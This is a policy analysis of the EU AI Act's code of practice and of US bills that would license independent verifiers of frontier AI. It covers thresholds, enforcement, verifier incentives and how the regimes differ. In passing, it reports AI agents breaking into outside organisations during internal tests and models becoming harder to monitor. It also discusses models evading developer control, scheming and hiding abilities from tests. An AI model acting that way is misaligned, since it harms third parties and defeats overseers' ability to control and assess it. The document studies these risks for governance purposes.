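A provider may rely on the code to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) says signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

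This is weaker than the presumption of conformity. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* notes that following the code does not by itself guarantee compliance. Suppose a company that signed the code runs every hacking test in its plan, and criminals then use its model to shut down a hospital network. If the company had followed a cited standard covering the duty, the Commission would have to show that the company departed from the standard or that the standard fell short of the law. Under the code, the Commission can ask directly whether the company mitigated the risk adequately.

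That uncertainty is appropriate while tests remain unreliable, though companies may dislike it. The code sets out what the Commission expects of them without obliging the Commission to trust those tests.

Under Article 55, a provider that does not sign the code has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The original version of Article 56 also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity within the Union", but legislators removed that power in July 2026. The Commission can still write common rules itself if the AI Office, its department for AI, finds the code inadequate, a fallback that resembles common specifications.

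artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as a bridge until harmonised standards for these models exist. By October 2026 the Commission had requested AI standards only for high-risk systems, so nobody knows how long the bridge has to last.

There may also be a gap between the code and the standard that replaces it. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code until a harmonised standard is "published", but a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. The Commission cited EN 18286 about two and a half months after it was published. Read literally, the Act could leave a frontier developer unable to rely on either the code or the standard for a similar period. Replacing "published" with "cited" would close the gap.

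### From the article to a decision about one model

The code's Safety and Security chapter turns the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk into a series of steps. These would apply, for example, to a signatory about to release a model that is good at hacking.

The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk. It then identifies the risks its model could pose. The chapter names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its likelihood and severity. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, adds safeguards if it is not, and reports its reasoning to the AI Office.

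The company must also decide who is responsible for this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them need enough staff, money, information and computing power to carry them out.

| Step | What the code requires | What the developer decides |
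|---|---|---|
| Identify | Consider cyber offence and the other named risks | Which further risks to add |
| Analyse | Test the model, estimate the risk and monitor the model after release | Which tests to run |
| Accept or reject | Set measurable risk tiers and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Where each tier begins and which tier is too high |
| Mitigate | Apply adequate safeguards | Which safeguards to use |
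| Assign responsibility | Allocate the four responsibilities and resource them | Which people or committees hold them |

The code gives developers the most discretion in deciding what level of risk is acceptable. For example, one signatory might require extra safeguards before releasing a model that breaks into a realistic test network in at least 10% of attempts, while another might set the threshold at 50%. A model that succeeded in 30% of attempts would then need the safeguards at the first company but not at the second, and both companies could comply with the code if they justified their thresholds. A customer who knew only that both had signed the code could not tell which had the stricter threshold.

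The second draft aimed for more uniformity, asking signatories to define tiers, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale" (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). A common scale would have helped anyone comparing two companies, but it requires agreement on what to measure, and the drafters had only months.

### Who signed and who refused

Euronews reported roughly 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The Commission's list now has 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The count is a weak measure of frontier safety, because the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

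xAI signed only that chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. It supported the safety measures but objected to the copyright rules as overreach. Meta signed nothing. It argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

Meta's objection is partly justified, because signatories accept specific procedures that the Act does not mention. But refusing to sign does not remove the uncertainty. If Meta provides a model with systemic risk, it still has to comply with Article 55, and it has to persuade the Commission that it complies without being able to point to the code, which the Commission has already accepted as a way to show compliance.

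The code is also vulnerable because it is voluntary. Large companies could leave and argue their cases separately if the Commission interpreted it too strictly, but signing it would mean little if the Commission were too lenient.

### Changing the code by interpreting it

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of the code, in particular "in light of emerging standards". So far, officials have refined the code mostly by explaining how they interpret it, partly through a task force of signatories that the AI Office chairs. The task force first met at the end of January 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*.

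At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, for example, the AI Office explained that data on how people use a model can be used in monitoring after release and in assessing systemic risk. Tests before release are therefore not enough. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office published its account of the meeting on 3 August.

At the same meeting, the AI Office restricted "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor's comparable model is already available, on the grounds that one more model adds little danger. The argument can be sound for a single release, but if every developer uses it, safeguards fall to the level of the least careful company. The AI Office will accept the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedures.

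The report on risk responsibilities, which the Commission published in October 2026, covers another part of the code in a similar way. It interprets the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a checklist. Neither document changed the code's text.

The AI Office can interpret the text quickly, but a signatory could dispute its reading. The Office also cannot use interpretation to set a numerical threshold that the text leaves to the developer.

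### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce model providers' duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and take a model off the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office began by requesting information from providers, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. In October, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed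 that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

By then the Commission had serious incidents to examine, as OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had informed the Commission before going public. But 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI attack from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the officials did not share what the companies had told them.

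In the autumn the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission then planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, though the decision might slip to January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

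The proceedings could settle how far the duty to mitigate systemic risk applies before a model's release, which matters more than any fine. The Act contains exemptions for research, and the attacks happened during internal tests, but Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the Commission agrees and the EU courts uphold its decision, the duty will cover much of what developers do before release. If the exemptions protect the companies, legislators will have to amend the law to cover such tests.

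Both companies signed the code, but this did not prevent the attacks. The attacks might have been worse or more frequent without the code, so they do not prove that it failed. They are still a reason to treat a signature as a promise about procedures rather than as evidence that a model is safe.

### The code and a harmonised standard compared

| | Code of practice | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
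| Drafting time | About nine months, from the opening meeting in September 2024 to publication | Almost 41 months from request to citation for EN 18286 |
| Authors | Independent experts, with input from companies, academics and civil society | Experts whom national standards bodies appoint |
| Approval | The Commission assesses adequacy, taking account of the AI Board's opinion | National bodies usually vote, and the Commission decides on citation |
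| Legal effect | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | A presumption of conformity |
| Revision | The AI Office can publish interpretations within weeks and encourage a review of the text | A new edition needs an enquiry, usually a vote, and a new citation |

The comparison makes the code look better than it should. Its experts could draw on safety policies that leading developers had already published, and they left companies to set the hardest numbers. They also missed their deadline of 2 May 2025, though by ten weeks rather than years. But these advantages don't explain the whole difference. The drafters also did not need national standards bodies to agree.

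Outsiders could also follow the work more easily. Pistillo quoted the code's second draft while the experts were still writing, and anyone can download the code for free. JTC 21's drafts are confidential, and readers usually have to buy the finished standards.

The code's main weakness is that one institution holds so much power over it. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, chairs the task force, interprets the text and investigates breaches, while the Commission itself decides whether the code is adequate. The English guidance on external walls had a similar weakness before the Grenfell Tower fire. The AI Board's opinion is some check on the Commission, and independent experts had a real role in the drafting. But neither the Board nor the experts can readily test a frontier model to see whether the code's procedures work.

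### Could standards bodies define the warning signs?

Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, proposes a way to make developers' thresholds comparable. Companies set these thresholds in policies to define how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards, but the wording is often loose. In OpenAI's 2023 policy, for instance, one threshold depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction, a phrase that two careful readers could apply differently.

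He would replace such thresholds with "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. To scheme against its developer, for example, a model presumably has to be able to recognise its own situation and reason about what the developer will do. Standards bodies such as ISO or CEN and CENELEC would agree on a list of these skills for each major danger, and companies would commit to specific safeguards once a model showed those skills.

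Companies would also prepare a safety case at set points, such as before internal use and before release, and would stop if they could not make a convincing one. Pistillo accepts that no frontier developer had published a full safety case when he wrote, so he would phase this part in.

If a harm requires a particular skill, a model that lacks the skill cannot cause the harm alone, so finding that a model lacks it is more useful than a low score on a general test. But testers can miss a skill that a model has. Suppose a serious cyberattack requires four skills, and each test detects its skill 90% of the time when the model has it. If the errors are independent, a rule that clears any model that appears to lack at least one of the four skills would clear a model that has all four about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>).

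The opposite rule would require safeguards as soon as the tests found any one skill. It would miss the capable model only if all four tests missed the skills they were looking for, which happens once in 10,000 cases. But many harmless models would need safeguards too, since ordinary programming assistants use some of the same skills. The calculation is also wrong if a model deliberately hides its abilities, because the tests would then tend to fail together. Tests for precursory capabilities are therefore more convincing as early warnings than as proof that a model is safe. A model may not even need a skill itself if it can use a tool or another model that has it.

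Pistillo acknowledges that an ISO standard usually takes about three years, and that a list could be out of date by then. He suggests that developers first agree on a partial list through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that standards bodies later refine it with other interested groups. As a precedent, he cites a measure of server efficiency that a smaller consortium developed and that later became an international standard.

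This would save time, but the companies would be the first to define the dangers that trigger their own duties. The code is a better place to start. The AI Office could propose a list of precursory capabilities for the four named risks, invite outside researchers to challenge it, and add it to the code at the next review. A standards body could then take over the parts that proved stable.

Under Pistillo's proposal, each company still chooses which skills trigger which safeguards, so a shared list would not settle how much risk is acceptable. But it would make those choices visible. If one developer restricted its models at the second warning sign for cyberattacks and another waited for the fourth, an official could see the difference and ask the developer that waited why.

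## Licensed verifiers in United States bills and laws

Several American bills would have private assessors supply the technical detail for frontier AI, instead of a standards committee or a code of practice. The government would state the safety goal and license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to judge whether developers meet it. Each IVO would propose its own tests and methods, so nobody would have to agree on a single standard.

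### From regulatory markets to private governance

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislators lack the specialist knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to the public. They propose requiring companies to buy oversight from private regulators. The government would set the required results and license the regulators, which would compete for customers and so have a reason to find better and cheaper methods.

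For self-driving cars, a government could set a maximum rate of serious accidents per million miles and let one private regulator rely on simulations and another on test tracks. After a few years, officials could count the accidents among the cars each regulator had approved and remove the worse regulator without understanding its methods.

There is no such count for frontier AI. A verifier might approve dangerous models for years before anything terrible happened, so officials would have to judge its methods as well as its results. Judging methods requires some of the expertise the market was supposed to supply.

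Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies instead of models, proposed a voluntary system of licensed private certifiers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer certified by one of these bodies would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. This would give developers a strong reason to join, but people harmed by such misuse would lose some of their ability to sue.

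### The FRONTIER Act's goal and the verifier's plan

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is closer to Hadfield and Clark's version, because the largest developers would have to hire a verifier. The bill applies to companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules and license the IVOs.

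The safety goal is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it when its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

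Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would review those requirements at least once a year and update them where necessary.

An organisation that wanted a licence would submit a plan covering:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use;
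- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them;
- how its methods would keep pace with changes in frontier AI; and
- its subcontractors and the qualifications of its staff.

The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. The plan would serve the same purpose as a harmonised standard, but each IVO would have its own, and no committee would vote on it.

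Suppose an IVO tests for hacking ability with a set of tasks, and a new model solves nearly all of them. The IVO could use harder tasks in its next assessment, unless the Under Secretary's rules required approval for every change. A European standards committee would need at least several months to replace the tasks.

### From assessment to loss of licence

The developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not get a bad report softened before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended corrections, and the IVO would then state whether that response was adequate.

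If the IVO concluded that new capabilities had made an earlier favourable finding invalid, it would have to report this within seven days. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to check whether someone else could reproduce the IVO's findings.

The assessments would cover models that a developer uses only internally, which is a strength because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It therefore would not have covered that attack.

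The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that technical change had made the IVO's methods obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified failed to meet the safety goal, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer had not carried out.

These rules give an IVO a reason to update its tests before anyone complains. Members of a standards committee have no such reason, because they lose nothing when their standard becomes outdated. But an official would still have to notice that the IVO's methods were obsolete, and might hesitate to revoke its licence if few other IVOs could take over the work.

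Developers would not need a certificate from an IVO before releasing a model. The bill's verification section sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for offences such as failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or not reporting. It sets no penalty for refusing a recommended correction, although the Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory.

If an IVO found a developer's safeguards against biological weapons too weak, and the developer promised only minor changes, the IVO could say publicly that those changes were inadequate. If it thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to refer the case within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

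The bill lacks enforcement options between bad publicity and an emergency order. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early. Its criticism is more credible because it supports the bill.

### Adequacy for the largest developers, compliance for the rest

The bill provides for two kinds of outside check. In the table, the amounts refer to the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

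| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| What it examines | Whether the developer has substantially followed its own framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough |
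| Who does it | A competent third party, which does not need a licence | A licensed IVO |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

A developer's framework might require extra safeguards once a model breaks into a test network in 50% of attempts. The auditor would check whether the developer ran the test and added the safeguards when required. The IVO would also consider whether 50% was too high. A developer with a lax framework could therefore do well in the audit but badly in the IVO's assessment.

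The largest developers would undergo both checks. The others would undergo only the audit, although the federal minimum requirements would limit how lax their frameworks could be. A company's spending is a reasonable guide to whether it can afford a full assessment, but not to how dangerous its models are. If one developer spent $9 billion and a competitor spent slightly more, their models could be equally capable, yet nobody would have to assess whether the first developer's safeguards were adequate.

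The thresholds are also seriously flawed because the Under Secretary could only raise them. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, and must take account of more efficient training. But more efficient training lets developers build dangerous models with less computing power, so the sensible response might be to lower the threshold, which only Congress could do.

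Counting the computing power used for later modifications, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), reduces the problem because some reasoning models would then cross the threshold. But a small model that matched last year's best one could still fall below it. The European Commission has more freedom because the AI Act lets it designate a dangerous model below the EU threshold.

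### The bill's prospects

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and it has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

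Trahan is now rewriting the bill. The July version would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Under her 19 November summary, stronger state laws would survive, but she had not published the new text by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The provisions on verifiers may also change.

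Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. These majorities probably help Trahan, but Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing. President Trump, who could veto either bill, has resisted measures that might slow the industry.

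At the federal level, outside auditing currently depends on an accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026. The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that it is voluntary.

Some states have passed frontier safety laws without waiting for Congress. Rep. Trahan's office named Illinois SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples of laws the July clause was aimed at. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the existing state laws make developers publish safety frameworks without guaranteeing that the frameworks are adequate.

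### California's SB 813

California's SB 813, which covers licensed verifiers, became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the official summaries of each version. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating IVOs. The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards and develop criteria, and it will designate organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature.

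The summary of the final version mentions duties for the agency and IVOs, but no requirement that developers hire an IVO. Using one therefore appears to be voluntary, and the law will produce assessments only if developers see some advantage in them.

An early version offered such an advantage. Private bodies would have certified AI models and applications under plans that the state's attorney general had accepted. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, though the person suing could have rebutted this with evidence. The final summary no longer mentions this presumption.

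The EU's presumption of conformity helps a company mainly in its dealings with public authorities, while the Californian presumption would have helped mainly against claims by people its model had harmed.

Suppose criminals used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sued the developer. The hospital would normally have to prove that the developer was careless. Under the early version, it would also have had to overcome the certificate, probably by finding fault with tests it took no part in and could not easily inspect.

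Another difference is that the European presumption rests on compliance with a standard that the Commission has checked and anyone can ask to read, whereas California's would have rested on the judgment of a private body using its own methods. Those methods are still unproven, so dropping California's presumption was wise, even though fewer developers may now volunteer for verification.

Intermediate versions of SB 813 would have taken effect only if a second bill, AB 1405, which dealt with the registration of AI auditors, also became law. They would also have required a state commission to develop standards for auditors and decide which ones qualified as IVOs. The final summary includes neither provision.

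### Choosing a lenient verifier

A developer that can choose its own verifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. An IVO would depend on fees from the companies it assessed, as the body that certified the Grenfell Tower panels did.

The bill's main safeguard against lenient verifiers is the threat of losing their licence. Fathom says this makes verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The threat is weak if officials wait for a disaster before revoking a licence. If a lenient verifier's approvals carry a 2% chance each year of a visible catastrophe, it has about a 90% chance (0.98<sup>5</sup>) of getting through five years without one, and in that time it could take customers from stricter competitors.

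Officials could revoke a licence if they found that verified models did not meet the goal, even if no one had been hurt. Extra assessments could provide the evidence. The bill also requires rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing sources of funding, and GAO, Congress's audit office, would report every year on how independent the IVOs were. How well this oversight worked would depend mostly on how often the Under Secretary ordered extra assessments.

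The bill protects IVOs from most lawsuits. Someone injured in a catastrophe could sue only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small organisation might refuse to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But the bill also removes the ordinary penalty for careless work. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from August 2026, warns against "a robust IVO market that enjoys immunity from its own negligent conduct".

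ARI would limit legal protection to the period when government examiners do the same work alongside the IVOs. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pass them on. IVOs would rotate between developers, and no developer could supply more than a set share of an IVO's revenue.

That cap would be hard to set in so small a market. If five developers each hired one IVO at the same fee, and the IVOs had no other income, a 25% cap would require every IVO to serve at least four developers. Only one IVO could do so, so there would be no competition. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, so the cap would probably have to start high, when IVOs would depend most on a few customers.

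### Where the experts would come from

Licensing private verifiers does not produce more people who can test frontier models. Many of those people work for the developers, and ARI says there is no healthy market in IVOs. The work is also becoming harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their actions harder to explain.

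The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole. This would help a general auditing firm without biologists, for example. IVOs may also be able to pay experts more than a government office can, and those experts could apply what they learn at one developer to the next, as far as confidentiality allows.

The bill also delays the duty to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to do the work, so developers would not have to hire a verifier before one is available. However, if no applicant qualified, nobody would have to assess whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems partly because standards were late, and the American bill would build a similar delay into the law.

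The delay could also end too soon for competition to develop. The waiting period would begin to run for every very large developer as soon as one IVO was licensed, and they might all have to hire the same firm. Revoking that firm's licence would then halt the assessments.

The government would also need its own experts, since the Under Secretary has to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate. Expert panels on particular risks would advise on licences. Reviewing a few plans is more manageable for officials than testing dozens of model releases. But an IVO's staff can carry out an excellent plan badly, and only someone able to repeat the test would notice.

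ARI would have government staff examine developers from the start, using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory if necessary. It expects that the government will eventually lack capacity rather than competence. That is optimistic, given the lack of technical expertise in government that Ball and Ramakrishnan described in 2025. Still, a government that never examines models itself will struggle to judge those who do.

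### Different verdicts on the same model

IVOs that use different methods can reach different results. For example, two IVOs that scored cheating differently could disagree about a model like GPT-5.6 Sol even if neither made a mistake.

The bill's definition of the goal adds to the problem. It is more specific than the AI Act's "acceptable" risk, because it says what to compare, but it gives no method for measuring either side. Suppose two IVOs agree that a model will bring benefits worth $40 billion a year and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. They disagree only about the annual probability of the catastrophe:

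| | Estimated probability | Expected loss per year | Do benefits outweigh risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First IVO | 1% | $10 billion | Yes |
| Second IVO | 5% | $50 billion | No |

Neither IVO could prove the other wrong, and the real task would be harder than the one in the example. An IVO would have to put a value on deaths and forecast the benefits of a model that people had barely begun to use, probably using the developer's own figures.

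Even with perfect measurements, the goal would permit some odd results. Suppose the first IVO was right, and a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve the probability to 0.5%. The safeguard would save an expected $5 billion a year, but the definition does not require it, because the model's benefits already outweigh the risk. The bill also allows more danger from more useful models. If this model's benefits doubled to $80 billion, it would pass even at a probability of 5%.

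The people who benefit may also differ from those who bear the risk. A developer's customers and shareholders could gain most of the $40 billion, while the victims of an attack might never have used the model. Legislators could partly address this by requiring developers to adopt any safeguard whose cost is small compared with the risk it removes, whatever the model's total benefits.

The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments to make verdicts more consistent. IVOs would describe their methods in each report, and developers would publish a redacted copy. The Under Secretary could order a second assessment to check the first, but the bill's verification section has no rule for which should prevail if they differ. ARI proposes that any marked difference between two assessments trigger a review and possibly a new examination.

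Some disagreement between IVOs is useful. If three IVOs test the same model for hacking ability in different ways and only one finds a dangerous ability, officials learn of a risk that a single standard test might have missed. But if each developer hires only one IVO, officials may see only the verdict of an IVO that found nothing.

### Rules that a developer can loosen

Another weakness of the compliance audit is that developers can change the framework they are audited against. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

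One argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may only help a less careful one. But Anthropic alone decided whether this argument was good enough. An auditor who compared the company's conduct with its policy could have reported full compliance before and after the revision, even though the revision weakened the commitment.

Under the bill before the House of Representatives, a large developer that made such a change would have to publish a justification within 30 days, and its framework would still have to meet the federal minimum. For the very largest developers, the IVO could also call the new version inadequate. But the bill does not stop a developer from weakening commitments that exceed the minimum, or the Under Secretary from lowering the minimum.

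ARI would have a regulator write binding standards for every developer's framework and revise them on a fixed cycle. The standards would draw on developers' existing practices, government analysis and independent research. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of the others. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety research justified it, but no change could reduce the public's margin of safety.

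Suppose the regulator required models to refuse 99% of a set of attack requests, and developers later found that monitoring suspicious accounts prevented more attacks. The regulator could lower the refusal requirement only if it showed that monitoring kept the public at least as safe. That would be difficult, because the two methods have no common measure. The regulator might keep an outdated rule to avoid having to prove this, or set the first standards low because it could not easily undo a mistake.

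Those drawbacks are worth accepting for the most serious hazards. Competition gives every developer a reason to weaken its commitments when others do, and a floor that applies to all of them removes much of that reason. With such a floor, the AI Act's code of practice would also not have needed special limits on "marginal risk" clauses.

Under ARI's proposal, the government would also permanently keep the power to decide whether a framework is adequate. IVOs could eventually check whether developers followed their frameworks, but only in areas where a regulator had certified that enough qualified IVOs existed. A favourable result would not give a developer immunity or a presumption against liability. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

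This makes it clearer who is accountable for the level of risk, but it also concentrates power, because the same government would write the standards and judge whether they were being met. The blueprint includes a GAO review before the scheme expires, but that review could come years after a bad standard took effect.

In the last phase of the blueprint, two IVOs would examine each developer in each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. The government would also continue to do some of the examinations itself. If the IVO chosen by the developer repeatedly found fewer problems than the other examiners did, officials would have evidence, before any catastrophe, that it was too lenient.
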